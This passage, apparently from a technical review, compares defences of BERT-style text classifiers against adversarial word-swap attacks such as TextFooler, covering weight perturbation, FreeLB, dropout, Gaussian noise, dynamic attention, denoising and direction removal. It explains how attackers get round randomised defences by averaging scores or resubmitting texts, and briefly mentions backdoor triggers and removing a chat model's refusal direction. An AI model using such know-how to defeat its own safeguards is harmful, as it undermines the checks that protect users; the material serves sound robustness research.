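The fraction *g*/‖*g*‖ gives the direction of the step, and *η* sets its size as a share of the weights' length. Suppose the weights are (3, 4), which have length 5, the gradient is (6, −8), which has length 10, and *η* is 0.01. The step is 0.05 × (0.6, −0.8), or (0.03, −0.04), and raises the loss by about 0.03 × 6 + 0.04 × 8 = 0.5. Training then calculates the gradient at (3.03, 3.96), returns the weights to (3, 4) and uses that gradient for the ordinary downhill step.

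*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), which developed this method for images, sets the step size separately for each layer because weights differ in scale between layers. In some networks, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change any output. A fixed step size would then be small relative to the first layer's weights and large relative to the second's.

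Adversarial weight perturbation favours flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. For example, suppose two solutions both have a loss of 0.1, but moving the weights a distance *d* away raises the loss by *d*² at the first and by 100*d*² at the second. At a distance of 0.1, the losses are 0.11 and 1.1. Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two solutions, but adversarial weight perturbation strongly favours the first.

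Random noise pushes much more weakly in this direction than adversarial changes, which raise the loss every time. A random change is about as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so most of its effect cancels out over many draws, leaving only the part that comes from curvature.

In the image experiments, adversarial weight changes helped much more than random ones. The networks had already learned from altered images, and adversarial changes of 0.5% of the weights' length raised their accuracy under attack from 52.8% to 55.4%. Random changes hardly helped at sizes up to 30%, and from 60% upwards they began to reduce accuracy. A random change had to be as large as the weights themselves to flatten the minimum as much as the 0.5% adversarial change did.

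By this measure, 10% dropout is a random change of 33%, close to the range where random noise achieved almost nothing. The comparison is rough because dropout zeroes whole columns of weights and gives each example its own noise, while the image experiments changed every layer's weights.

### Why would flat minima help against altered inputs?

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that perturbing a layer's input or its weights changes its output *Wx* in a similar way. Shifting the input by *δ* adds *Wδ* to the output, and shifting the weights by Δ*W* adds Δ*W x*.

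In the 2-by-2 example, raising the first input from 4 to 4.1 moves the output from (13, 15) to (13.2, 15). Raising the top-left weight from 2 to 2.05 does the same. If the model's later layers tolerate one of these changes, they will tolerate the other.

An attacker can choose a different change for each text, while a change to the weights affects all texts at once. A weight change that mimics the effect of an attack on one text may affect another quite differently.

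In Zhang and colleagues' tests on images, training with harmful weight changes alone raised accuracy under a weak attack from 3.4% to 25.4% and clean accuracy from 76.0% to 78.7%. Training on altered images raised accuracy under attack to 57.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 64.2%.

They also analysed a simple linear classifier that can use one reliable feature and many weak ones that an attacker can easily reverse. Disturbing the inputs and disturbing the weights both make the classifier rely more on the reliable feature, but by very different amounts. If the weak features have strength 0.1, an input disturbance of size 0.05 doubles the relative weight on the reliable feature. By their approximation, disturbing the weights by the same amount raises that relative weight by less than 0.2%.

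Flatness alone doesn't guarantee robustness. In the 2020 image experiments, stopping training early gave the flattest minimum of the methods compared, but not the highest accuracy under attack. A flat minimum narrowed the gap between training and test results, but test results can still be poor if training results are poor.

Dropout also leads to flatter minima. *Dropout in Training Neural Networks* (2021) reports this for ordinary gradient descent, and Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, attribute it mainly to a penalty that dropout in effect adds to the loss. For a squared-error loss, the penalty is half the variance that dropout adds to a linear score. When they trained small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, test accuracy was about the same with this penalty as with dropout, at over 88%, and was 79% with neither.

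Zhang and Xu illustrate flatness by moving the weights in a random direction. A minimum can be flat in most directions but steep in a few, and adversarial weight perturbation searches for the steep ones. So hidden-state dropout has a related effect, but the flatness it produces may not be the kind that matters most for attacks.

### Disturbing the embeddings as well

Xu and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments on text, existing methods that perturb only the weights gave "inferior robustness" and took a long time to train, though they give no figures. They therefore combined weight perturbation with FreeLB, which perturbs the word embeddings.

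FreeLB adds a small random shift to the embeddings of each training text. It then adjusts the shift several times, each time using the gradient to move it in the direction that raises the loss most, within a fixed limit. Each gradient calculation also produces a gradient for the weights, with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients and updates the weights once at the end.

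Dropout can interfere with this search for the worst shift. If dropout draws a new mask at every step, each step is computed on a different network. *FreeLB* treats the mask as a change to the model's "effective parameters", so it also views dropout as weight noise. To avoid the interference, it keeps one mask for all the steps on a batch.

FreeLB's developers mainly wanted to improve accuracy on clean text, and it raised BERT's score on a standard set of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4. Its benefit as a defence is modest. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* that it raised BERT's average accuracy on a collection of attacked texts from 35.4% to 37.6%. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that perturbing embeddings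 mostly improves performance on ordinary text, and that altering the training text gives better robustness.

Xu and colleagues' method handles each batch like this:

1. Start with the current weights and a small random shift in the embeddings.
2. Calculate the gradient and move the weights uphill, towards a higher loss, by 0.001% of their length.
3. Calculate the gradient again at the new weights. Save the part for the weights, and use the part for the embeddings to move the embeddings uphill.
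4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times in total, without resetting the weights, so that the uphill moves add up.
5. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary downhill step, using the average of the ten saved gradients.
6. Take a small extra step in the opposite direction to the accumulated uphill moves.

The last step, the accumulated term, combines the uphill moves from the current batch in equal parts with the direction built up over earlier batches, then caps the length of the result. Moves from successive batches reinforce each other if they point in similar directions and partly cancel if they don't. Unlike the temporary uphill moves, this step permanently changes the weights, so its main effect may be to speed up training.

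### How well did it work?

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on short film-review sentences from SST-2, AG News articles and IMDB reviews. They compared their method with FreeLB++, a stronger version of FreeLB from Li, Xu and colleagues, and with FreeLB combined with the weight perturbation developed for images. They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset and averaged the results over three training runs. The last three columns give accuracy under attack, in per cent:

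| Texts and training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, no defence | 92.2 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 28.0 |
| SST-2, FreeLB++ | 92.4 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 33.1 |
| SST-2, FreeLB with weight perturbation | 92.4 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 35.6 |
| SST-2, full method | 92.0 | 31.3 | 24.6 | 43.1 |
| AG News, no defence | 94.5 | 14.2 | 21.9 | 38.2 |
| AG News, FreeLB++ | 95.3 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 55.2 |
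| AG News, FreeLB with weight perturbation | 94.4 | 32.0 | 29.0 | 58.6 |
| AG News, full method | 95.2 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| IMDB, no defence | 92.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 18.3 |
| IMDB, FreeLB++ | 93.3 | 15.8 | 10.3 | 26.1 |
| IMDB, FreeLB with weight perturbation | 93.3 | 18.8 | 13.5 | 28.6 |
| IMDB, full method | 93.2 | 36.0 | 15.9 | 39.9 |

The full method barely reduced clean accuracy. On SST-2 and IMDB, its accuracy under TextFooler was about 18 to 20 points higher than that of FreeLB++, far more than sampling error could explain. On AG News, it did no better than FreeLB with the simpler weight perturbation.

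The simpler version added much less, gaining 1.5 to 3.8 points over FreeLB++ under TextFooler. With 1,000 texts, the standard-error formula used for entity recognition gives margins of 3 to 4 points, so each gain could be due to chance. However, eight of the nine comparisons across the three attacks showed a gain. Adding the same weight perturbation to another method of perturbing embeddings helped in only six of nine comparisons.

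The large gains therefore depend on details of the full method. When Xu and colleagues removed the accumulated term from the method in a separate test on SST-2, it still beat FreeLB combined with the simpler weight perturbation, but it needed more passes through the training data to reach the same accuracy. The simpler combination was still improving after 35 passes, so it may have done worse partly because it learns more slowly.

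The advantage also shrank against attacks that had to stay closer to the original meaning. Xu and colleagues repeated the tests with limits on the share of words an attacker could change, the similarity of the altered text and the number of queries. Under TextFooler, these are the percentage points of accuracy that the full method gained over FreeLB++:

| Texts | Ordinary attack | Restricted attack |
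|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.0 | 7.6 |
| AG News | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| IMDB | 20.2 | 10.2 |

Since crowd workers judged that most of TextFooler's ordinary swaps do not preserve meaning, the restricted results are probably the better guide. The full method still does better in them. On IMDB, it kept 58.4% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for FreeLB++ and 26.9% with no defence.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far an altered text moved the hidden states. They compared each layer's average hidden state for the original text with that for a version the attacker had changed until the model was about to switch labels. The training methods differed more in the deeper layers, and the hidden states of more robust models generally moved less. So perturbing the weights and embeddings during training also seems to have made the hidden states more stable, which is the aim of hidden-state dropout.

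### What does it cost to train?

Ordinary fine-tuning calculates the gradient once per batch, and dropout adds almost no computation. Xu and colleagues' algorithm calculates the gradient about 20 times per batch, twice in each of its ten steps. They acknowledge that training takes longer but don't give the time in hours. In the 2020 image experiments, adversarial weight perturbation added only about 8% to training time, because training already used ten rounds of altered images per batch and needed one extra step for the weights.

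The extra computation may also explain some of the benefit. Xu and colleagues tried different numbers of steps on SST-2, with these accuracies under the restricted TextFooler attack:

| Steps per batch | FreeLB++ | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.7 | 30.3 |
| 5 | 27.5 | 36.8 |
| 10 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| 15 | 36.2 | 38.4 |

With ten steps each, the full method leads FreeLB++ by nearly 9 points. But it calculates two gradients per step and FreeLB++ only one, so it is fairer to compare five steps of the full method with ten of FreeLB++, which reduces the lead to 3 points. The full method did worse with 15 steps than with ten. Xu and colleagues think this is because too much disturbance makes the model respond too weakly to real differences between texts.

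After training, the model runs at normal speed. It also has no randomness, so the repeated queries that weaken test-time dropout don't work against it.

### Which is the better defence?

The most direct comparison is the entity-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which training-time dropout roughly tied with weight perturbation in English and beat it in Chinese. They cite Flipout as their perturbation method, so the perturbation was random, and the experiment does not show how dropout would compare with adversarial weight perturbation. They also don't state how large the noise was. Judging by the image results, small noise would have done almost nothing, and very large noise could have made the model worse.

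Comparing Xu and colleagues' results with Shen and colleagues' tests of test-time dropout doesn't show which method works better either. Xu and colleagues report accuracy under attack, which converts roughly into attack success rates. By that conversion, their full method lowered TextFooler's success rate from 87% to 66% on SST-2, from 85% to 67% on AG News and from 91% to 61% on IMDB. In Shen and colleagues' tests on fine-tuned BERT, the effect of test-time dropout ranged from a large fall in attack success on emails to a small rise on tweets.

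But the results for the defended models can't be compared between the two studies, because the undefended models performed so differently. TextFooler succeeded against an undefended BERT about nine times in ten in Xu and colleagues' tests, but less than half the time in Shen and colleagues' tests.

Xu and colleagues' undefended models may be the more useful evidence about training-time dropout. If they fine-tuned these models with BERT's usual 10% dropout, then models trained with ordinary dropout kept only 8.5% to 14.2% accuracy under TextFooler, and the other methods improved on that. Higher dropout rates or dropping chosen units might still help.

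A fair test would fine-tune the same BERT model separately with several dropout rates, with random weight noise of matching size, and with adversarial weight perturbation, then attack each version with TextFooler. Each method would need several training runs and the same amount of computation. It would also make sense to combine dropout with weight perturbation, since both can be used in the same training run.

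### Weight perturbation in newer language models

Interest in flat minima has continued, but often for reasons other than defence. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization* (2021) used harmful weight changes to fine-tune T5, the text generator that did badly with test-time dropout. The aim was better results on ordinary data, and T5's performance on language tasks improved.

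*Beyond Magic Words* (2025) applies the idea to the prompts of large language models instead of their weights. It looks at how much performance varies among prompts with similar meanings, and searches for a prompt that still works well when reworded. This doesn't require access to the model's parameters or gradients. It could make a model's instructions less sensitive to wording, but it leaves the model unchanged.

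The computation needed for repeated gradient calculations still puts developers off. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* gives it as a reason for seeking defences that perturb nothing during training. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a formal reasoning competition, tried FreeLB on a small multilingual model and scored 57.53, the same as with a penalty for inconsistent predictions that takes less computation. When the team moved to a larger model, they dropped FreeLB and kept the penalty.

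## How does dropout compare with other ways of disturbing or cleaning hidden states?

Of these methods, only dynamic attention has been compared directly with dropout on language models. It does worse than dropout against most attackers who query the live model, but much better against an attacker who keeps resubmitting a text that fooled a noise-free copy of the model. Other researchers have added Gaussian noise to hidden states, trained a layer to clean them up, or removed some directions from them. Several report large gains, but none tested dropout alongside their own method.

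| Method | What it does | Retraining | Random when answering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Sets random units to zero | None beyond ordinary fine-tuning | Yes |
| Gaussian noise | Shifts units by small random amounts | None | Yes |
| Dynamic attention | Weakens the influence of the most-attended tokens | None | Yes |
| Denoising | Adds noise, removes it with a trained layer and averages the results | One extra layer | Yes |
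| Component removal | Subtracts the direction a text's tokens share most | Fine-tuning with the module in place | Yes, in its fast version |
| Learned subspace | Keeps a few learned directions | Fine-tuning, usually with adversarial training | No |

### Gaussian noise

Hoang and colleagues call their defence AdvFooler. It adds noise to the hidden state at every layer:

*z*ₗ₊₁ = *f*ₗ(*z*ₗ + *ε*)

Here *z*ₗ is the hidden state entering layer *l*, *f*ₗ is the layer, and *ε* is a fresh Gaussian draw with variance *ν*. This noise has the same typical size for every unit, whereas dropout noise grows with the magnitude of the unit's activation. Small Gaussian noise therefore barely changes BERT's few very large activations, but dropout sometimes sets one of them to zero.

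The defender chooses *ν* by raising it until accuracy on a small set of clean texts falls by a chosen amount (at most 1% in the experiments). In Hoang and colleagues' tests, adding more noise improved protection until clean accuracy began to drop, after which both got worse. A defender could choose a dropout rate the same way.

| Model and texts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Queries |
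|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 95.1 → 93.7 | 36.8 → 50.1 | 317 → 701 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 95.1 → 94.2 | 41.0 → 53.3 | 336 → 717 |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.1 → 91.9 | 11.9 → 49.1 | 439 → 2,759 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.2 → 92.7 | 11.4 → 63.7 | 456 → 3,255 |

(The first row breaks the 1% rule. Hoang and colleagues list the loss as 0.5 points, but their own accuracy figures give about 1.5.)

AdvFooler's gains are much larger on IMDB's long reviews than on short news items, which fits the argument that noise disrupts word rankings more in longer texts. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* reports that on SST-2's short film-review sentences, AdvFooler raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler only from 6.3% to 11.6%.

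Which tokens get the noise also matters. On IMDB, BERT kept 49.1% accuracy under TextFooler when the noise went only into the marker at the start of the text, whose hidden state the classifier uses. With noise in every token, it kept 30.2%, and its accuracy on unattacked text was a point lower. On AG News the two versions were nearly tied. Ordinary dropout disturbs every token, so dropout on the start marker alone might be worth testing.

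Hoang and colleagues measured a 2.6% increase in running time on the IMDB test set. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* reports a 50% increase on a paraphrase task, so the slowdown seems to depend on the set-up.

They also let TextFooler average repeated readings, a closer test than the image experiments of how an averaging attack would work against dropout in text. With the usual query limit, the attack ran out of queries, and accuracy on AG News rose from 50.1% to 70.2%. With ten times as many queries, accuracy fell to 41.0%, not far above the undefended model's 36.8%. On IMDB, accuracy under the same attack was 41.2%, compared with 11.9% for the undefended model. Averaging therefore removed most of the protection on AG News's short texts and much less of it on IMDB's long ones.

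The noise helped less against adversarial texts created on a copy of the model without noise. Hoang and colleagues created such texts with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose word changes. Adding noise raised accuracy on AG News only from 37.7% to 48.3%, even with a majority vote over five noisy passes.

### Dynamic attention

Shen and colleagues based dynamic attention on the observation that attacked texts draw the model's attention to irrelevant words. In one of their examples, an attack on a positive product review changed "Great" to "Grande" and "love" to "iike", and both altered words received a lot of attention in the late layers.

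The defence works like this in each layer:

1. Add up the attention that each token receives from all the others, over all the layer's attention heads (separate attention calculations that run side by side).
2. Draw a random whole number *m* between 10% and 20% of the number of tokens.
3. Put the *m* most-attended tokens in a set *T*, leaving out special markers.
4. Multiply the attention paid to those tokens by a factor *β* between 0 and 1.

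If *A*[*i*, *j*] is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, the new weight is

*A′*[*i*, *j*] = *β* × *A*[*i*, *j*] if *j* is in *T*, and *A*[*i*, *j*] otherwise

For fine-tuned BERT, *β* is 0, so the chosen tokens pass no information to the others in that layer. The example review has 36 tokens, and each layer blocks between three and seven of them. One layer blocked "Grande", another blocked a piece of "iike", and the model labelled the review correctly. HiddenCut also blocks attention to tokens that receive a lot of it, but only during training.

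The remaining attention weights keep their original values. If a token gave 40% of its attention to the silenced tokens, it now mixes in information from the sentence with only 60% of the usual total weight. It also keeps its own earlier hidden state, which bypasses the attention step.

Shen and colleagues tested their claim that attention is at fault by running attacked texts with the attention weights from the original texts. Fine-tuned BERT then correctly labelled 90.6% of the TextFooler texts it had previously misclassified. But the original weights came from texts the model had classified correctly, so they may have contained information about the right label.

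These are the results for fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews under TextFooler, in per cent except for the number of queries:

| | No defence | Dropout | Dynamic attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.0 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Query attack success | 47.5 | 45.2 | 52.9 | 50.9 |
| Average queries | 379 | 745 | 651 | 656 |
| Successful text works a second time | 100 | 26.3 | 24.8 | 12.9 |
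| Text from a noise-free copy works | 100 | 46.6 | 33.5 | 31.7 |
| Same text works within ten tries | 100 | 93.2 | 47.5 | 55.7 |

Against a live query attack, dynamic attention was worse than dropout and apparently worse than no defence at all. Its advantage, shown in the last row, is that it seems to correct about half of the attacked texts consistently, whereas the model's confidence fluctuates more with dropout. The standard deviation of that confidence on attacked texts averaged 0.104 with dynamic attention and 0.374 with dropout.

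With ten tries per text, the attacker succeeded on about 23% of all the reviews TextFooler attacked when the model used dynamic attention, and 44% when it used dropout. However, the attacker developed these texts on a copy of the model without either defence. Shen and colleagues did not allow ten tries with texts developed against dynamic attention itself, which would be the harder test.

The pattern mostly holds in the other settings. TextFooler's query attack succeeded less often against dropout than against dynamic attention in five of seven combinations of model and dataset. Dynamic attention did better in all seven when the attack text came from a noise-free copy of the model, and in all five of the ten-try tests.

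The comparison somewhat favours dynamic attention, because Shen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many values on Amazon reviews altered to attack a noise-free model, but kept dropout at 10%.

The two defences can be combined by applying dropout to the hidden states while dynamic attention silences tokens. Only 12.9% of the texts that fooled the combined model once fooled it again, and these made up about 7% of all the reviews attacked. Shen and colleagues recommend the combination for fine-tuned and prefix-tuned BERT and for GPT-2. But it did worse than dynamic attention alone in all five ten-try tests, presumably because dropout made the predictions waver again. It also reduced accuracy on clean text more, especially with prompt-tuning, where accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.6%.

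Shen and colleagues tried two attacks designed to get round dynamic attention. One accepted only edits that kept the model's attention on mostly the same tokens as in the original text, and the other only edits that left attention spread fairly evenly. The second attack's texts fooled the defended model 55% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary TextFooler, but the restriction was so tight that the attacker found such texts for only 7% of reviews, down from 48%. Neither attack averaged the model's scores.

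Dynamic attention also damaged T5's output much less. Shen and colleagues used a gentler version that left the top 10% of tokens alone and set *β* to 0.6. On clean text, its BLEU score against T5's normal output was 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.61 to 0.65 for dropout. Under attack, dynamic attention raised all six scores by 0.01 to 0.05, while dropout lowered all six. Dynamic attention also cut the success rate of the BadNets backdoor from 100% to below 10%, probably because the trigger word attracts a lot of attention. It stopped only some of the triggers in a second backdoor attack.

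The method needs no retraining. Shen and colleagues say it adds no computational overhead but give no running times. Ranking the tokens should take little computation compared with the rest of the layer.

### Adding noise and then removing it

In *DiffuseDef*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) borrowed an idea from image generators, which learn to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. They put a small network, the diffusion layer, between BERT's encoder and its classifier. They added a known amount of noise to the hidden states of clean texts and trained the layer to predict that noise. The encoder and classifier stayed fixed, so training the layer took only about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

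When the model answers, the encoder runs once. The method then makes ten slightly noisy copies of the final hidden states, passes each through five rounds of denoising, averages the ten results and gives the average to the classifier. The noisy copies follow the formula

*h′* = √(1 − *b*) × *h* + √*b* × *ε*

where *ε* is standard Gaussian noise and *b* is 0.0001. The initial noise therefore has a standard deviation of only 0.01 per unit. Ten per cent dropout, by comparison, typically changes a unit by a third of its size.

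Li and colleagues added the diffusion layer to a BERT model already trained with FreeLB++, the method that perturbs word embeddings. These are the results in per cent, where QNLI is a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question:

| Texts | Clean: FreeLB++ | Clean: with DiffuseDef | TextFooler: FreeLB++ | TextFooler: with DiffuseDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.0 | 94.8 | 54.7 | 84.5 |
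| IMDB | 94.3 | 94.4 | 44.2 | 82.1 |
| QNLI | 90.3 | 90.3 | 45.6 | 66.7 |

Most of this gain depends on the trained denoiser. Without it, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 57.1%, hardly better than FreeLB++ alone. This is as expected, because averaging ten copies with tiny noise nearly recovers the original hidden state. Averaging many dropout masks on the final hidden state before a linear classifier would also have little effect, because dropout leaves the average score unchanged. Denoising a single copy without averaging gave 64.2% accuracy. Leaving out adversarial training mattered much less, with accuracy still at 80.3%.

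It is less clear that the denoiser cleans attacked texts, because it reduced the distance between the hidden states of clean and attacked texts by only about 15%. Some of the protection may come from disrupting the attacker's search, as with other random defences. In support of this, TextFooler needed about twice as many queries on AG News, and fewer texts had a single word that stood out as important.

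Attackers who used the model's gradients also did better. Under one such attack on AG News, accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 19.6% for FreeLB++ alone. The main tests did not include attackers who average scores or resubmit texts.

DiffuseDef needs more computation for every answer. BERT takes about 46 billion operations to process a text of 256 tokens, and DiffuseDef raises this to 96 billion with one round of denoising and 267 billion with five. Li and colleagues found that, with averaging, the extra rounds made little difference. Voting over ten full passes of the model would take about 460 billion operations.

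### Removing directions

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* takes the final hidden states of all the tokens in a text, finds the direction in which they are largest overall, and subtracts it. If *X* is the matrix with one row per token and *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new matrix is

*X′* = *X* − *Xvv*ᵀ

Suppose a text has two tokens with hidden states (4, 1) and (4, −1). The main direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which keeps the differences between the tokens without the large component they share. Removing the refusal direction from a chat model is the same operation, but here the direction is found separately for each text and no one has to know what it means.

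PURE removes one direction from the hidden states. The reasoning is that common words and a few dominant units pull all the hidden states in that direction, which gives attackers a predictable weakness. PURE then mixes the tokens using a simple attention step with no trained parameters, and averages them. The model is trained with this module in place through ordinary fine-tuning, and takes about 10% longer to answer.

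On SST-2, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. Removing the direction accounts for little of this gain by itself. Accuracy under attack was 10.3% when ordinary averaging replaced the attention step, and 16.1% when the attention step was used without the removal.

Randomness seems to contribute to PURE's robustness too. PURE finds the main direction with a fast approximation that starts from random vectors. Replacing the approximation with an exact calculation lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on the paraphrase task, where the undefended model had 2.3%. If removing the main direction were the whole explanation, the exact version should have worked at least as well. PURE may therefore share some of test-time dropout's weakness to repeated queries, but the paper does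 not test this.

The method was also weaker on a newer type of model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%. Removing three raised it to 13.2% but lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

*Subspace Defense* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the strongest directions, which looks like the opposite of PURE, but the two methods measure strength differently. In PURE, the strongest directions reflect what the tokens within one text share. Zheng and colleagues compare many texts after subtracting the average, so their strongest directions are the ones that distinguish texts from each other, including positive from negative reviews. They found that clean texts vary mainly along a few of these directions, and that attacks cause changes mostly along others.

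Their method learns which directions to keep. The classifier reads a hidden state of 768 numbers. One linear layer compresses this to between five and ten numbers, and another expands it back to 768. The layers are trained to reproduce the original hidden state, with a penalty for statistical dependence between the part they keep and the part they discard. The penalty is meant to stop traces of an attack from remaining in the part they keep.

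Combined with adversarial training, this method kept 46.3% accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler, compared with 29.4% for FreeLB and 6.1% with no defence. On IMDB it kept 78.6%, compared with 34.7% and 5.3%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point on SST-2 and rose slightly on IMDB. The parts depend heavily on each other, since accuracy under attack on IMDB fell to 41.3% without the independence penalty and to 45.5% without adversarial training.

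The two extra linear layers must help mainly by changing what the encoder and classifier learn. Zheng and colleagues describe the classifier as linear, and two linear layers followed by a linear classifier are equivalent to a single linear classifier. An ordinary output layer with the right weights would therefore give identical answers from the same hidden states. This means the layers can't work only by filtering out the attack when the model answers, as their name suggests.

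Zheng and colleagues don't report running times, but with ten directions the two layers need only about 15,000 multiplications per text. The defence also has no randomness, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same text.

### Where do these methods stand against adversarial training?

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) benchmarked text defences on six datasets, but did not test dropout as a defence or any method that adds noise to hidden states. It covered three kinds of adversarial training, two kinds of label smoothing (training the model towards slightly less certain labels), a method that stops the training loss from falling too low, and two versions of temperature scaling, which adjusts the model's confidence during training. Temperature scaling did best overall. Wang and Lin also warn that a very overconfident model can seem robust because its scores barely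 change, which gives the attacker little information to guide the attack. Noisy scores can also make a model seem more robust than it is.

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* offers a more useful comparison, because it tested Gaussian noise and component removal in the same setting as adversarial training and label smoothing. These are the results for BERT on SST-2 and on SUBJ, a task of telling opinions from factual statements. The accuracies are in per cent, and the last column compares answering time with that of the undefended model:

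| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SUBJ, clean | SUBJ, TextFooler | Answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 6.3 | 97.4 | 25.3 | 1.0 |
| FreeLB | 92.2 | 10.8 | 97.5 | 44.4 | 1.0 |
| PGD, another form of adversarial training | 91.2 | 12.6 | 97.2 | 46.9 | 1.0 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.3 | 18.1 | 97.5 | 38.6 | 1.1 or less |
| AdvFooler | 90.6 | 11.6 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 |
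| PURE | 90.9 | 30.4 | 96.8 | 67.9 | 1.1 |

Gaussian noise performed about as well as adversarial training on SST-2 and worse on SUBJ. PURE performed best against TextFooler attacks on five of the six classification datasets in the study, though its own developers ran the tests.

The other papers' results can't be added to this ranking because their attack settings differ. On AG News, for example, TextFooler reduced an undefended BERT's accuracy to 36.8% in Hoang and colleagues' tests, 14.7% in Zheng and colleagues' and 10.2% in Li and colleagues'.

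Only Shen and colleagues' Amazon experiments make this comparison for dropout itself. TextFooler's query attack succeeded 45.2% of the time with dropout, 47.5% with no defence, 49.7% against a model with a layer that filters out information the task doesn't need, and 53.7% against a model trained on attacked texts (adversarial training). Dropout had the lowest rate, but only its difference from adversarial training is clearly larger than sampling error, and adversarial training had made the model no harder to attack than it was with no defence.
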